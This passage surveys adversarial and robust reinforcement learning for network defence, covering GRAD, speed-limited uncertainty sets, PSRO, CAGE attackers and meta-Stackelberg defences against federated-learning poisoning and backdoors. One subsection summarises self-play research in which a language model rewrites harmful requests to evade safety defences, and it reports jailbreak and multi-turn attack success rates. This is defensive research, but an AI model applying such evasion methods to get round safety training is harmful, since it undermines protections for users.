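Other researchers have trained neural networks to withstand disturbances that change gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, use the example of wind, which rarely blows hard from the south-east at one moment and from the north-west at the next. Their adversary adds a disturbance x_t to what an agent observes or does, subject to two limits:

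‖x_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

The usual setting for ε̄ was one fifth of ε, so the adversary needed at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the limit on change has no effect, and the problem is the standard one.

Their method, GRAD, trains an agent against a growing collection of learned adversaries. On five simulated walking and running bodies, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than the strongest competitor's when gradually changing disturbances corrupted what the agent observed. When the disturbances altered a simulated humanoid's actions, GRAD led by 40 per cent if they changed gradually and by 17 per cent if they could change freely. Some of this advantage may come from longer training, since GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps and one family of competitors for 2 or 10 million.

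Liang and colleagues also found that a tighter limit on change could make a trained adversary more harmful. One competing method, WocaR-PPO, lost the most reward when ε̄ was 0.02, and did better as they relaxed the limit. In principle, this can't happen with a best-responding adversary, because a looser limit still allows every attack that a tighter one does. The researchers suggest that having fewer attacks to choose from made a good one easier to find. If so, the adversaries with more freedom had not found their best attacks, and earlier tests with such adversaries may have made agents look more robust than they were.

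Zouitine and colleagues limit the change in physical properties such as mass. They collect these properties in a list of numbers ψ, which the adversary can change by at most L per step. They then add ψ to the state, which gives a Bellman equation with a stationary solution:

V(s, ψ) = max over a of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′, ψ + b) ].

Here the next state s′ follows the probabilities for ψ + b. The speed limit helps because the agent knows the current ψ and because the same ψ governs every state, which makes the set non-rectangular. If the agent cannot see ψ, the problem is partially observable, and the equation no longer guarantees that a good fixed policy exists.

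The experiments used five simulated bodies, each with three uncertain properties scaled from 0 to 1. With L = 0.001, a property takes at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. Scores are scaled so that an agent without robust training (TD3) gets 0 and one trained for the worst case with unlimited jumps (M2TD3) gets 1. A score of 3 therefore means three times M2TD3's improvement over TD3, not three times its reward. The table shows averages over the five bodies.

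| Training | Worst slow change | Worst fixed setting | Average fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random settings | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, ψ hidden | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, ψ visible | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Preparing for sudden jumps hurt performance when the properties changed slowly. In that case, M2TD3 did worse than an agent trained on random settings, which did not plan for the worst case. Training with the speed limit nearly tripled M2TD3's improvement, even when the agent could not see ψ.

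The results for the worst fixed setting are less clear. The agent that could not see ψ matched M2TD3 on average, but on the four-legged "ant" it scored −0.06, no better than without robust training. A fixed setting satisfies any limit on how fast settings can change, so the theory should cover this case and the shortfall must come from the training.

Zouitine and colleagues also let the properties change 100 times faster than in training, and report that their agents still beat those trained by standard methods. These changes were random, so the result is little evidence of how the agents would do against an opponent who picks the most harmful ones. An attacker with a stolen password can also switch to a completely different tactic within an hour, which no useful speed limit would allow.

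### Planning with a belief about the attacker

The planner in Ružejnikov and Guy's *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (2026) maximises expected reward rather than guarding against the worst case, despite the paper's title. It estimates the probability of each attacker action in each state from how often the attacker has chosen it there, and treats these estimates as correct. It also assumes that the defender sees the attacker's action after every step, which Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge is often unrealistic in security.

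Value iteration with this belief converges if the attacker's policy is fixed. For attackers who learn, Ružejnikov and Guy assume that both sides' policies eventually stabilize. The counts weight old and new observations equally, so the defender is as slow to notice a late change of tactics as one who averages all samples. The researchers suggest gradually forgetting old counts as future work.

Their equation also contains an unrealistic assumption about who moves first:

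V(s, b) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) · [ r + γ · Σ_b′ π̂(b′ | s′) · V(s′, b′) ].

Here π̂ is the belief about the attacker. The defender's best action a depends on the attacker's action b, so the equation values the future as if the defender will see each attack before responding. In the two-server game, it puts the loss on every future day at zero, because a defender who knows where the attack will come can always block it. Against an attacker who picks a server by coin toss, the true loss is 0.5 per day. A planner using this equation would choose this game over a sure loss of 0.1 per day.

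The researchers tested the method in a game on a 7 × 7 grid, where two players compete for two coins and a player wins by collecting both. Moves go in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the planner won and lost after 40,000 games of training, averaged over 1,000 runs. The remaining games were draws.

| Opponent | Planner knows the rules: won / lost | Planner learns the rules: won / lost |
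|---|---|---|
| Script that heads for the nearest coin | 16.8% / 12.9% | 5.0% / 16.1% |
| Q-learning | 40.6% / 1.4% | 26.9% / 4.1% |
| Q-learning that tracks the planner's actions | 44.2% / 0.8% | 38.2% / 1.7% |

The planner did far better against the two opponents that learned than against the script, which never adapted but had the coins' locations. An opponent that adapted but played badly was not dangerous. When the players could also push each other, the planner that had to learn the rules won 29.4 per cent of its games against ordinary Q-learning and lost 22.4 per cent. Ružejnikov and Guy did not freeze the planner and train an opponent to beat it, so the results do not show how exploitable it is.

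### Choosing the uncertainty set

A robust guarantee does not cover attacks outside the uncertainty set. Suppose a defender has recorded 100 footholds in 1,000 clean hours and uses the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hourly risk of a foothold, about 0.08 to 0.12, as its uncertainty set. Restoring at the first foothold then guarantees an average reward of about 0.89 per hour. If the attacker steals the password that raises the risk to 0.8, the average falls to 0.56. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a tactic the attacker had not yet used.

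The defender could widen the set to include risks up to 0.8. The best worst-case policy is then to wait for a breach before restoring, which lets intruders reach the server but guarantees about 0.59 per hour instead of 0.56. If nobody steals the password and the risk stays at 0.1, however, waiting earns about 0.81 instead of 0.91. The defender gives up 0.10 per hour in the usual case to gain 0.03 in the worst one.

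An even wider set may give no guidance. In the earlier example, an attacker could design a suspicious process to wipe the disks if the defender killed it, or to wipe them if the defender left it alone. If the set allows both designs and the worst case is chosen separately for each action, the disks are wiped whatever the defender does, so a robust planner has no reason to prefer either action.

A limit on the rate of change raises the same problem, because the planner must know L_p and L_r in advance. A quiet record shows how fast the attacker has changed tactics so far, not how fast it could. Even a correct limit may protect a policy for only a short time. Zouitine and colleagues prove that a fixed policy's worst-case value changes per step by at most

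γ · L_P / (1 − γ)² + L_r / (1 − γ),

where L_P limits the sum of the absolute changes in the transition probabilities. Suppose the foothold risk can change by only 0.0001 per hour, so that L_P is 0.0002, and the rewards stay fixed. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows the value to change by about 2 points per hour. The largest possible value is 100, so after about 50 hours the bound guarantees nothing, although the risk has changed by at most 0.005.

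Some researchers make the set smaller by assuming limits on where the attacker can interfere. Liang and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu, which assumes that only a few states will deviate from their normal behaviour. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe a 2013 method by Shiau Hong Lim, Xu and Mannor that learns how far an adversary can alter the model and then performs almost as well as the minimax policy. A defender using this method has to observe interference to learn about it, which is dangerous if the interference leads to a trap.

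### Worst-case averages and traps

Discounting makes robust guarantees easier to prove but gives distant traps little weight. A policy with an excellent guarantee can therefore still permanently lose control of the network within three weeks.

Judging policies by their worst-case long-run average reward would give such a loss its full weight. But without discounting, a round of value iteration may not shrink the error, and the worst-case average may depend on the starting state. Robust average-reward theory often avoids these difficulties by assuming that the process settles into a single recurring set of states under every policy and every model in the uncertainty set. This requires the ergodic condition to hold for everything the attacker might do.

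An attacker who can disable repairs can easily violate this condition. Suppose the uncertainty set for the small network includes an attacker who sends no emails but sabotages every repair. Under that model, a clean network stays clean and a breached one stays breached, even if the defender behaves sensibly. The network then has two recurring sets, and its long-run average depends on where it starts.

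If the attacker always sends some emails, every policy that keeps the network online leads to a permanent breach under the sabotage model. A breached network earns no reward, and neither does one that is kept offline. The worst-case average reward is therefore zero for all policies, so robust planning does not rank a careful defender above a negligent one.

A backup system that the attacker cannot reach removes this problem, because every model in the set then includes a way back.

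## Does training the attacker and the defender together produce a robust defender?

A robust planner protects only against the models that someone has put in its uncertainty set. In joint training, the attacker learns in the simulator alongside the defender, so it can find harmful tactics that nobody specified, provided the simulator includes the actions they need.

### Taking turns

The simplest form of joint training is alternation. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to simulated robots, borrowing from a branch of control engineering that treats modelling errors as a hostile force. In the terms used here, their procedure is:

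1. Give both sides random policies.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the defender against it for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the defender and train the attacker, whose reward is the defender's with the sign reversed.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the policies settle.

Each phase is an ordinary MDP for the side that is learning, but the sequence of phases may never settle.

The adversary in these experiments pushed on chosen parts of a robot's body, such as the feet. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task. On four of the five tasks, agents trained with the adversary had a higher average reward than agents trained without it, even when nothing pushed them. The fifth task was too easy to show a difference. Agents trained with the adversary also performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction, and against new adversaries trained to attack the finished agents. The adversary's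 strength has to be chosen carefully, because one with too much force can always stop the robot from doing its task.

Hicks and colleagues recommend that network simulators let attackers and defenders evolve together "where feasible", but report no experiment that tests this. They still see a use for fixed attackers early in development, when a predictable opponent makes bugs easier to find.

### Going round in circles

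Suppose the defender in the two-server game has a third option: splitting its guards between the servers, which stops 60 per cent of attacks on either. The table shows the defender's average reward per day.

| Defence | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | −1 |
| Guard B | −1 | 0 |
| Split the guards | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Alternating training can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the attacker always hits A. The defender learns to guard A, so the attacker learns to hit B. The defender then learns to guard B, and the attacker goes back to A. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players always pick the move that beats their opponent's last one.

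The defender also forgets how to guard A when it learns to guard B, although it guarded A perfectly one phase earlier. A neural network has the same problem if it trains only against the latest attacker, because nothing in its reward preserves what it learned about earlier ones.

The cycle never includes the minimax policy of splitting the guards, which loses 0.4 points a day against any attacker. This is because each attacker in the cycle has a single target, and guarding only that server is always better. The result also depends on when training stops, because the defender loses nothing after a defender phase and one point a day after an attacker phase.

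### A high score against a weak attacker

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that agents can fail against adversaries very similar to the ones they trained with. They repeated the robot training with different random starting values, then tested each robot against adversaries from the other runs. Robots trained with one adversary scored well against their own and very badly against the others. Robots trained with three adversaries, one picked at random for each episode, did well against all of them.

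Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to walk east in a wind. If its only adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south knocks it over. They point out that a high reward in training may only mean that the adversary was weak.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots without an adversary, on eight unfamiliar variations in friction. A one-legged hopper scored an average of 472 after ordinary training, 913 after training with one adversary and 1,598 after training with three. A four-legged robot improved much less, with scores of 2,908, 3,206 and 3,272 respectively. On a separate set of changes in mass and friction, the hopper trained with one adversary did slightly worse than the one trained with none. This conflicts with the earlier success of Pinto and colleagues. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest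 that the earlier adversary worked because its designers had carefully chosen where it could push.

On the hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries and generally declined as more were added. The total amount of training was fixed, so each extra adversary left less training for the others. This may explain the decline, but the researchers did not establish that it does.

### Best responses to a mixture

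The double oracle method builds the population systematically. Each side keeps a pool of policies. In every round, the method finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to the two pools, meaning a mixture for each side that neither can improve on using its own pool. It then looks through the full game for each side's best response to the other's mixture, and adds it to the pool. In the game with split guards, this takes four rounds:

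| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Equilibrium of the pools | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Hit A | Guard A; hit A | Hit B |
| 2 | Guard A | Hit A, hit B | Guard A; hit B | Guard B |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Hit A, hit B | Half and half on both sides | Split the guards |
| 4 | All three | Hit A, hit B | Split the guards; half and half | Nothing |

In round 3, the defender has to prepare for both attacks at once, so splitting the guards becomes its best response. The method stops when neither side has a better response in the full game, so the defender's final mixture is a minimax policy.

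Finding an exact best response is impractical on a large network. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that uses deep reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. PSRO estimates the payoffs between the pools by simulation and lets users choose how to weight past opponents. If users put all the weight on the latest opponent, the cycle returns. The researchers report that PSRO policies depended much less on their particular training partners than the policies of independent learners did.

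Each new policy requires a training run and simulated games against the whole opposing pool. With 20 policies on each side, there are 400 pairings to evaluate, or 40,000 episodes at 100 per pairing. In the worst case, double oracle adds every deterministic policy to the pools, and the small network with 24-hour episodes has 2⁷² of them. Approximate responses bring back the problem of weak attackers, because PSRO may stop when its learning algorithm fails to find a better attack even though one exists.

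### PoolFlip and the limits of a varied pool

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of PSRO on an abstract security game. An attacker and a defender compete to control one resource for 100 steps, and neither is told when the other seizes it. A player earns 1 point for each step it holds the resource, loses 1 for checking who holds it, and loses 2 for seizing it. Five attackers follow fixed rules, such as seizing the resource every four steps, seizing it in bursts, or checking regularly and seizing it back after losing control.

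The researchers trained some defenders on mixtures of the five attackers. Two of these mixtures gave more weight to harder opponents, with difficulty judged by whether the defender held the resource for at least 50 or 70 per cent of the game. Another defender trained against one attacker after another. The researchers then created seven new attackers by changing the timing of the existing ones. The table shows average rewards.

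| Defender's training | Five training attackers | Seven new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Equal mixture | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Weighted mixture, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Weighted mixture, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

Separate specialists for the five training attackers averaged 40.0. The defender trained on one attacker after another scored 23.5 against its final opponent, nearly matching that attacker's specialist, which scored 23.7. It scored 9.2 against its second opponent, the burst attacker, while the specialist scored 42.0. This looks like forgetting, but the defender still did fairly well against its first opponent, so the order of training does not fully explain the scores.

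That defender had also come to depend on the attackers' timing. It scored 21.9 against the attacker who strikes every four steps, but −10.4 against one who strikes every six. The best mixture-trained defender scored 29.6 against the slower attacker.

However, the new attackers are a mild test. Six of the seven act less often than the versions used in training. The seventh strikes six times per burst instead of three, and against it even the best defender's score fell from 27.1 to 4.2.

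None of these attackers learns. In a separate experiment with a smaller penalty for checking, Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the defender to the pool of opponents. The defender then did worse against the rule-based attackers, because it was also learning to beat those earlier versions. Adding opponents to a pool can make a defender worse against the opponents it is likely to face.

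### Giving the attacker new actions

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) note in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* that earlier joint training on simulated networks kept the attacker's available actions fixed. They gave the attacker two new actions on the CAGE 2 network. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary exploit.

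No existing script used these actions, so the researchers had to train attackers to use them. The simulator's original reward gave little credit for intermediate progress, so the researchers replaced it with a behaviour tree, a structured plan that rewards each completed stage. The stages were to flood at least three machines as a distraction (if flooding was available), move from the user machines to the servers and then to the critical server, and keep disrupting that server.

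They trained these attackers against two frozen defenders, Cardiff University's competition winner and KEEP, a graph-based defender by King and colleagues. They repeated each training run four times and kept the most successful attacker. The table shows the share of time steps in which that attacker disrupted the critical server. The scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, never disrupted it.

| Attacker's actions | Cardiff, original reward | Cardiff, staged reward | KEEP, original reward | KEEP, staged reward |
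|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealth | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

The Cardiff defender was already vulnerable to the original actions, but only a well-trained attacker revealed this. KEEP shows that a weak attacker can make a defender look safer than it is. With flooding available, an attacker trained on the original reward never disrupted the critical server, while one trained on the staged reward did so 43 per cent of the time.

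Even the stronger attackers were probably not best responses. The attacker with both stealth and flooding could have ignored flooding and copied the attacker that had only stealth, yet it disrupted the server less often. One possible reason is that its reward encouraged it to flood machines first.

The researchers then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. Before retraining, KEEP's average reward was −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. The table shows its other average rewards.

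| Attacker's actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| With flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| With stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Retraining removed more than 90 per cent of KEEP's loss to each attacker with new actions. The learned attacker with stealth alone still disrupted the critical server 8 per cent of the time, but the other learned attackers no longer did. After retraining, KEEP lost between 2 and 10 more points per episode to the old scripts. The largest increase was against B-line, where its loss rose by two thirds, but neither script disrupted the critical server.

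These scores were measured at the end of a defender phase, which is also when the defender in the two-server game looks perfect. Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained KEEP only against attackers it had trained with and did not train a new attacker against it. The results show that a defender can learn to stop a new attack it trains against without forgetting the old ones, but they don't show how quickly an attacker could find another way in.

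The designers also chose the two new actions and wrote the plan for using them. A defender's owner could do the same for a technique that has just appeared elsewhere, but not for one that nobody on the defending side has imagined.

### Self-play for safer language models

Developers who train language models to refuse harmful requests face a similar problem, because people keep finding new ways to phrase them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request to get past the defences, then responds to it as the defender, and a separate classifier judges the exchange. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

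Liu and colleagues prove that, at an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. Suppose a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If any request led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that request every time and push the score below zero, so the policies would not be in equilibrium. The guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach exactly in practice. Also, "safe" here means safe according to the reward model.

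In the experiments, self-play made the models safer but not fully safe. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74.2 per cent of the time before training, 50.5 per cent after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2 per cent after self-play. On another benchmark, the two methods did about equally well, with harmful answers 10.6 per cent of the time after self-play and 10.4 per cent after training on fixed attacks.

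Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen model used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attempts, while the self-play attacker did not use any single tactic in more than 30 per cent. The model trained through self-play complied with slightly fewer of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, 96.9 per cent instead of 99.2.

Liu and colleagues then tried attack methods that self-play had not used. A method that repeatedly refines a single message succeeded in 10.8 per cent of cases, down from 21.8 per cent against the original model. A method that spreads the attack over several messages still succeeded in 66 per cent, down from 76. The self-play attacker had only ever sent one message per game, which may explain why the multi-message method did better, but that method also used a different model to plan its attacks. Because both comparisons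 are with the original model, they do not show how much of the improvement came from self-play and how much from additional safety training of any kind.

### Attackers from outside the training loop

A true minimax defender's guarantee would hold regardless of the attacker's algorithm or training budget. In practice, joint training stops before it produces such a defender, so robustness still depends on which algorithm the attacker uses and how long it trains.

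Changing the attacker's algorithm is a hard test, since even an adversary trained from a different random start defeated the robots trained with one adversary. On CAGE 4, Trident's attack programs did far more damage than PPO attackers, so a defender trained jointly with PPO attackers could look robust but still be vulnerable to other methods.

These experiments provide little evidence about how much more damage an attacker could do with longer training. Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker for 12,500 episodes and did not report results for longer training. The owner of a trained defender could stop updating it, train new attackers against it with several algorithms for increasingly long periods, and check whether the damage levels off. Even if it does, all the algorithms may have missed the same attack.

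More training cannot compensate for actions that are missing from the game. If the attacker in the two-server game finds a third server that nobody guards, the minimax defender loses a point every day. Similarly, no trained attacker with the original actions disrupted KEEP's critical server, but one with the stealthy exploit did so 71 per cent of the time. Potteiger and colleagues did not report whether a defender retrained for flooding also resists the stealthy exploit, or the reverse, so their results do not show whether practice against one new action helps against another that the defender has never met.

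## Can a defender learn in advance how to adapt to a new attacker?

Potteiger and colleagues' defender learned to stop a new kind of attack, but only after retraining against it in a simulator. On a live network, there may be little time to retrain and few examples to learn from. Meta-learning is meant to speed up retraining by finding a starting point from which a few updates are enough to handle each attack, rather than a single policy that withstands them all.

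### Training for the first few updates

Let θ be the numbers that define the defender's policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ, ξ) be its expected return against an attack of type ξ. Ordinary training on a mixture of attacks maximises the average of J(θ, ξ). Meta-learning maximises the average after an update:

max over θ of E_{ξ∼Q} [ J( θ + η · ∇J(θ, ξ), ξ ) ].

Q is the distribution of attack types in training. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the return fastest, and η is the step size. In practice the defender estimates the gradient from a few episodes against the attack.

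The two-server game shows how the two objectives differ. Let p be the probability of guarding server A, and suppose the attacker always hits A or always hits B, with equal probability. Before any update, a defender with p = 1 and one with p = ½ both lose 0.5 per day on average, so ordinary training does not favor either. The gradient is +1 if the attacker hits A and −1 if it hits B. With η = ½, one update moves the defender with p = ½ to the correct server in both cases, reducing its loss to zero. The defender with p = 1 loses nothing if the attacker hits A, but if the attacker hits B, the update moves it only to p = ½, where it still loses 0.5 per day. Its average loss after the update is therefore 0.25.

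Algorithms find such a starting point with two nested loops:

1. Draw a batch of attack types from Q.
2. **Inner loop:** for each type, start from θ, play some episodes and take one or a few gradient steps. This gives an adapted policy θ_ξ.
3. **Outer loop:** change θ so that the adapted policies do better, then return to step 1.

One popular method, MAML, calculates how a change in θ would affect the adapted policies. This requires second derivatives of the return, which take a lot of computation to estimate. Another method, Reptile, moves θ towards the average of the adapted policies. In the two-server game, a Reptile defender that starts at p = 0.9 moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, approaching 0.5.

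*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) is an early application of meta-learning to changing environments and to opponents.

### Attacks on a shared model

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a meta-learned defence for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected devices, called clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the updates.

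A malicious client can send an update that harms the model. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse overall. A backdoor attack teaches it to give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image.

Li and colleagues treat this as a Markov game in which the state is the current model and each round is one step. In each round, the defender, which is the server, chooses how large an update may be, what share of extreme values to discard before averaging, and how strongly to clip or prune the finished model's neurons. The server's reward rises as the model makes fewer mistakes. An attack type specifies each malicious client's objective, method and configuration details such as the trigger.

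The server builds a simulator for pre-training. It starts with 100 or 200 real images, uses a generative model to produce more, and simulates 10 clients instead of the real 100. The simulated attackers can include some that use known methods and some trained with reinforcement learning. The trained attackers stand in for methods the defender has never seen, because they optimize for long-term goals and can imitate many other attacks.

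During the real run, the defender updates its meta-policy for 50 or 100 rounds, a tenth of the total. Because it does not have the clients' data, it must estimate its reward from generated images, simulated triggers and blurred images reconstructed from the clients' updates.

### Preparing for an attacker who responds to the update

Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* that ordinary meta-learning is not enough, because an attacker who learns can find a way around the adapted defence. They instead use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender commits to a meta-policy and a rule for updating it, and the attacker chooses its best response to the resulting defence.

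In a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's θ solves

max over θ of E_{ξ∼Q} E_τ [ J_D( θ + η · ∇̂J_D(τ), φ\*_ξ, ξ ) ],

where τ is a record of play, ∇̂J_D(τ) is the gradient estimated from it, and φ\*_ξ is the policy of an attacker of type ξ that maximises

E_τ [ J_A( θ + η · ∇̂J_D(τ), φ, ξ ) ].

Without the update, this is the older Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender chooses the best fixed policy against an attacker of unknown type. Li and colleagues object that a fixed policy doesn't use what the attacker's moves reveal about its type.

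In the two-server game, suppose the attacker hits A with probability q, both while the defender collects data and afterwards. Starting from p = ½, one exact gradient step with η = ½ moves the defender to p = q, where its daily loss is 2q(1 − q). The loss is zero if the attacker always hits the same server, and it peaks at 0.5 when q = ½. The defender therefore exploits a predictable attacker and still gets the minimax value against the best response, as long as the attacker keeps the same q throughout.

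*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the training procedure. For each attack type in the batch, the procedure adapts the defender, trains the attacker against the adapted defender until the attacker stops improving, and then updates the defender against that attacker. The meta-policy then moves towards the average of the resulting policies. The main addition to ordinary alternating training is that the attacker trains against the defender after it has adapted.

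### What the convergence proof covers

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in a number of iterations of order ε⁻², each using on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples. Here ε is the limit on how steeply either side's return can still rise when that side changes its policy. Halving ε takes four times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples in each, so the total number of samples rises at least 64-fold.

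Each sample is a complete simulated training run. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, the theorem calls for 100 iterations of 10,000 runs each. The experiments also used 100 iterations, but with only ten runs in each, one for each of ten attacks. They also used Reptile, whereas the proof covers the version with second derivatives.

A small slope is necessary for an equilibrium but does not rule out a much better policy further away. The proof also assumes that whatever helps one side hurts the other, which fits untargeted poisoning. But a backdoor attacker, as Pan and colleagues describe it, wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs, so its interests partly coincide with the defender's. The proof further assumes that no policy is only locally best. This assumption has some experimental support, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical justification.

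A separate result bounds how much the defender's return after adapting to an attack not seen in pre-training can differ from its average return after adapting to the pre-training attacks. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the new attack and the pre-training attacks, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under them.

This distance is large even for slightly unfamiliar attacks. Suppose that in 1 per cent of rounds, a new attacker makes a move that no training attacker ever makes. Over 200 rounds, the chance of at least one such move is about 87 per cent, so the distance is at least 0.87. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is about 87 points. Under the result, the return against the new attacker could therefore be 75 points below the training average. The result also assumes that all attack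 policies are fixed, so it does not cover a new attacker who responds to the adapted defence.

### How well the defence worked

Li and colleagues used two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs in ten categories. Between 5 and 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. The table compares ordinary meta-learning on the photographs after 500 rounds with plain averaging, which has no defence, and with a combination of two existing defences that the researchers tuned by hand. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. Chance alone would produce a success rate of about 10.

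| Attack | Plain averaging | Hand-tuned defence | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| Inner product manipulation (poisoning) | 13.7 / 3.1 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| Local model poisoning | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| Single backdoor | 71.4 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| Distributed backdoor | 70.1 / 78.2 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
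| Inner product manipulation and single backdoor | 31.0 / 82.2 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| Local model poisoning and distributed backdoor | 11.2 / 18.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

The large gains over the hand-tuned defence are against the distributed backdoor, where each malicious client plants only part of the trigger. Most other differences are small, and some may be due to chance, since the researchers fixed the random seeds and did not report the spread of results. The defender's pre-training had also included all four basic attacks, though not the combinations, and none of the attacks adapts.

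Attackers trained with reinforcement learning were a harder test. Ordinary meta-learning, pre-trained only on attacks that follow fixed methods, adapted slowly to them on the digits and failed to adapt on the photographs. The meta-Stackelberg defence adapted quickly on both. It also did well against local model poisoning, which was not in its pre-training, and was only slightly worse than a version pre-trained on it.

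On the digits, Li and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks that were new to the defence. The model's accuracy was 86.9 per cent under the first and 87.2 per cent under the second, compared with 86.5 per cent under the familiar learned attack. But the second was a restricted form of the familiar attack, with one number to choose instead of three, so a good result against it is not surprising.

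The defense failed more clearly against backdoors with an unknown trigger. When the defender knew the attacker's target label but not the trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. Reconstructing the trigger during the run reduced the damage considerably.

The researchers also tested each stage alone against inner product manipulation. On the digits, the complete method reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, pre-training without adaptation reached 61.3 per cent, and adaptation from a random starting policy reached 41.3 per cent. On the photographs, ordinary meta-learning with both stages reached 68.6 per cent, pre-training alone reached 12.8 per cent, and adaptation alone reached 37.6 per cent. Pre-training alone was therefore no better on the photographs than plain averaging, which reached 13.7 per cent.

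The defence also depends on the quality of its simulator. With 20 real images of digits instead of 100, two of the ten digits were missing from the sample, and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent.

The attackers in these experiments never retrain after the defender adapts. Li and colleagues trained the learned attackers against the meta-policy before the first round of the real run, so the results only show how the defender adapts to an attacker who has prepared for it in advance.

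### Meta-learning on a simulated company network

In a more recent study, *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of attacker program to steal data from a simulated company network that had no defender. They trained the programs on five versions of the network and tested them on a sixth, which differed from the others only in its IP addresses.

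| Attacker | Updates its policy on the new network | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | No | 6.0% |
| Reptile | Yes | 2.8% |
| MAML | Yes | 40.0% |
| Q-learning on the roles of machines | No | 65.5% |
| Language model | No | 95.1% |

Even this small change made some attackers fail completely. One that used a neural network to estimate Q-values succeeded every time on the five computer networks it trained on, but never on the sixth. Its description of the state included the addresses, so it treated a familiar situation with new addresses as a new one.

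MAML did much better, but it first practised on the new network for 150 episodes of up to 100 steps each. A defender that faced one incident a day would need five months to collect that many episodes. MAML's success rate at the end of training was only 35 to 42 per cent, so its main problem was probably learning the task rather than transferring what it had learned.

Reptile never learned steadily and did no better than random choice. Li and colleagues relied on Reptile in their experiments, which had only three settings to tune, so their success may not carry over to network defence, where there are many more actions.

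The best attacker trained in the simulator replaced each address with a description of the machine's role, such as a controlled host running a certain service. This made all six networks look alike, so the attacker could do well without adapting. If the designer knows what will change, leaving it out of the state can work better than learning to adapt to it. But relabelling can't remove the changes when an attacker switches tactics, because more than names change.

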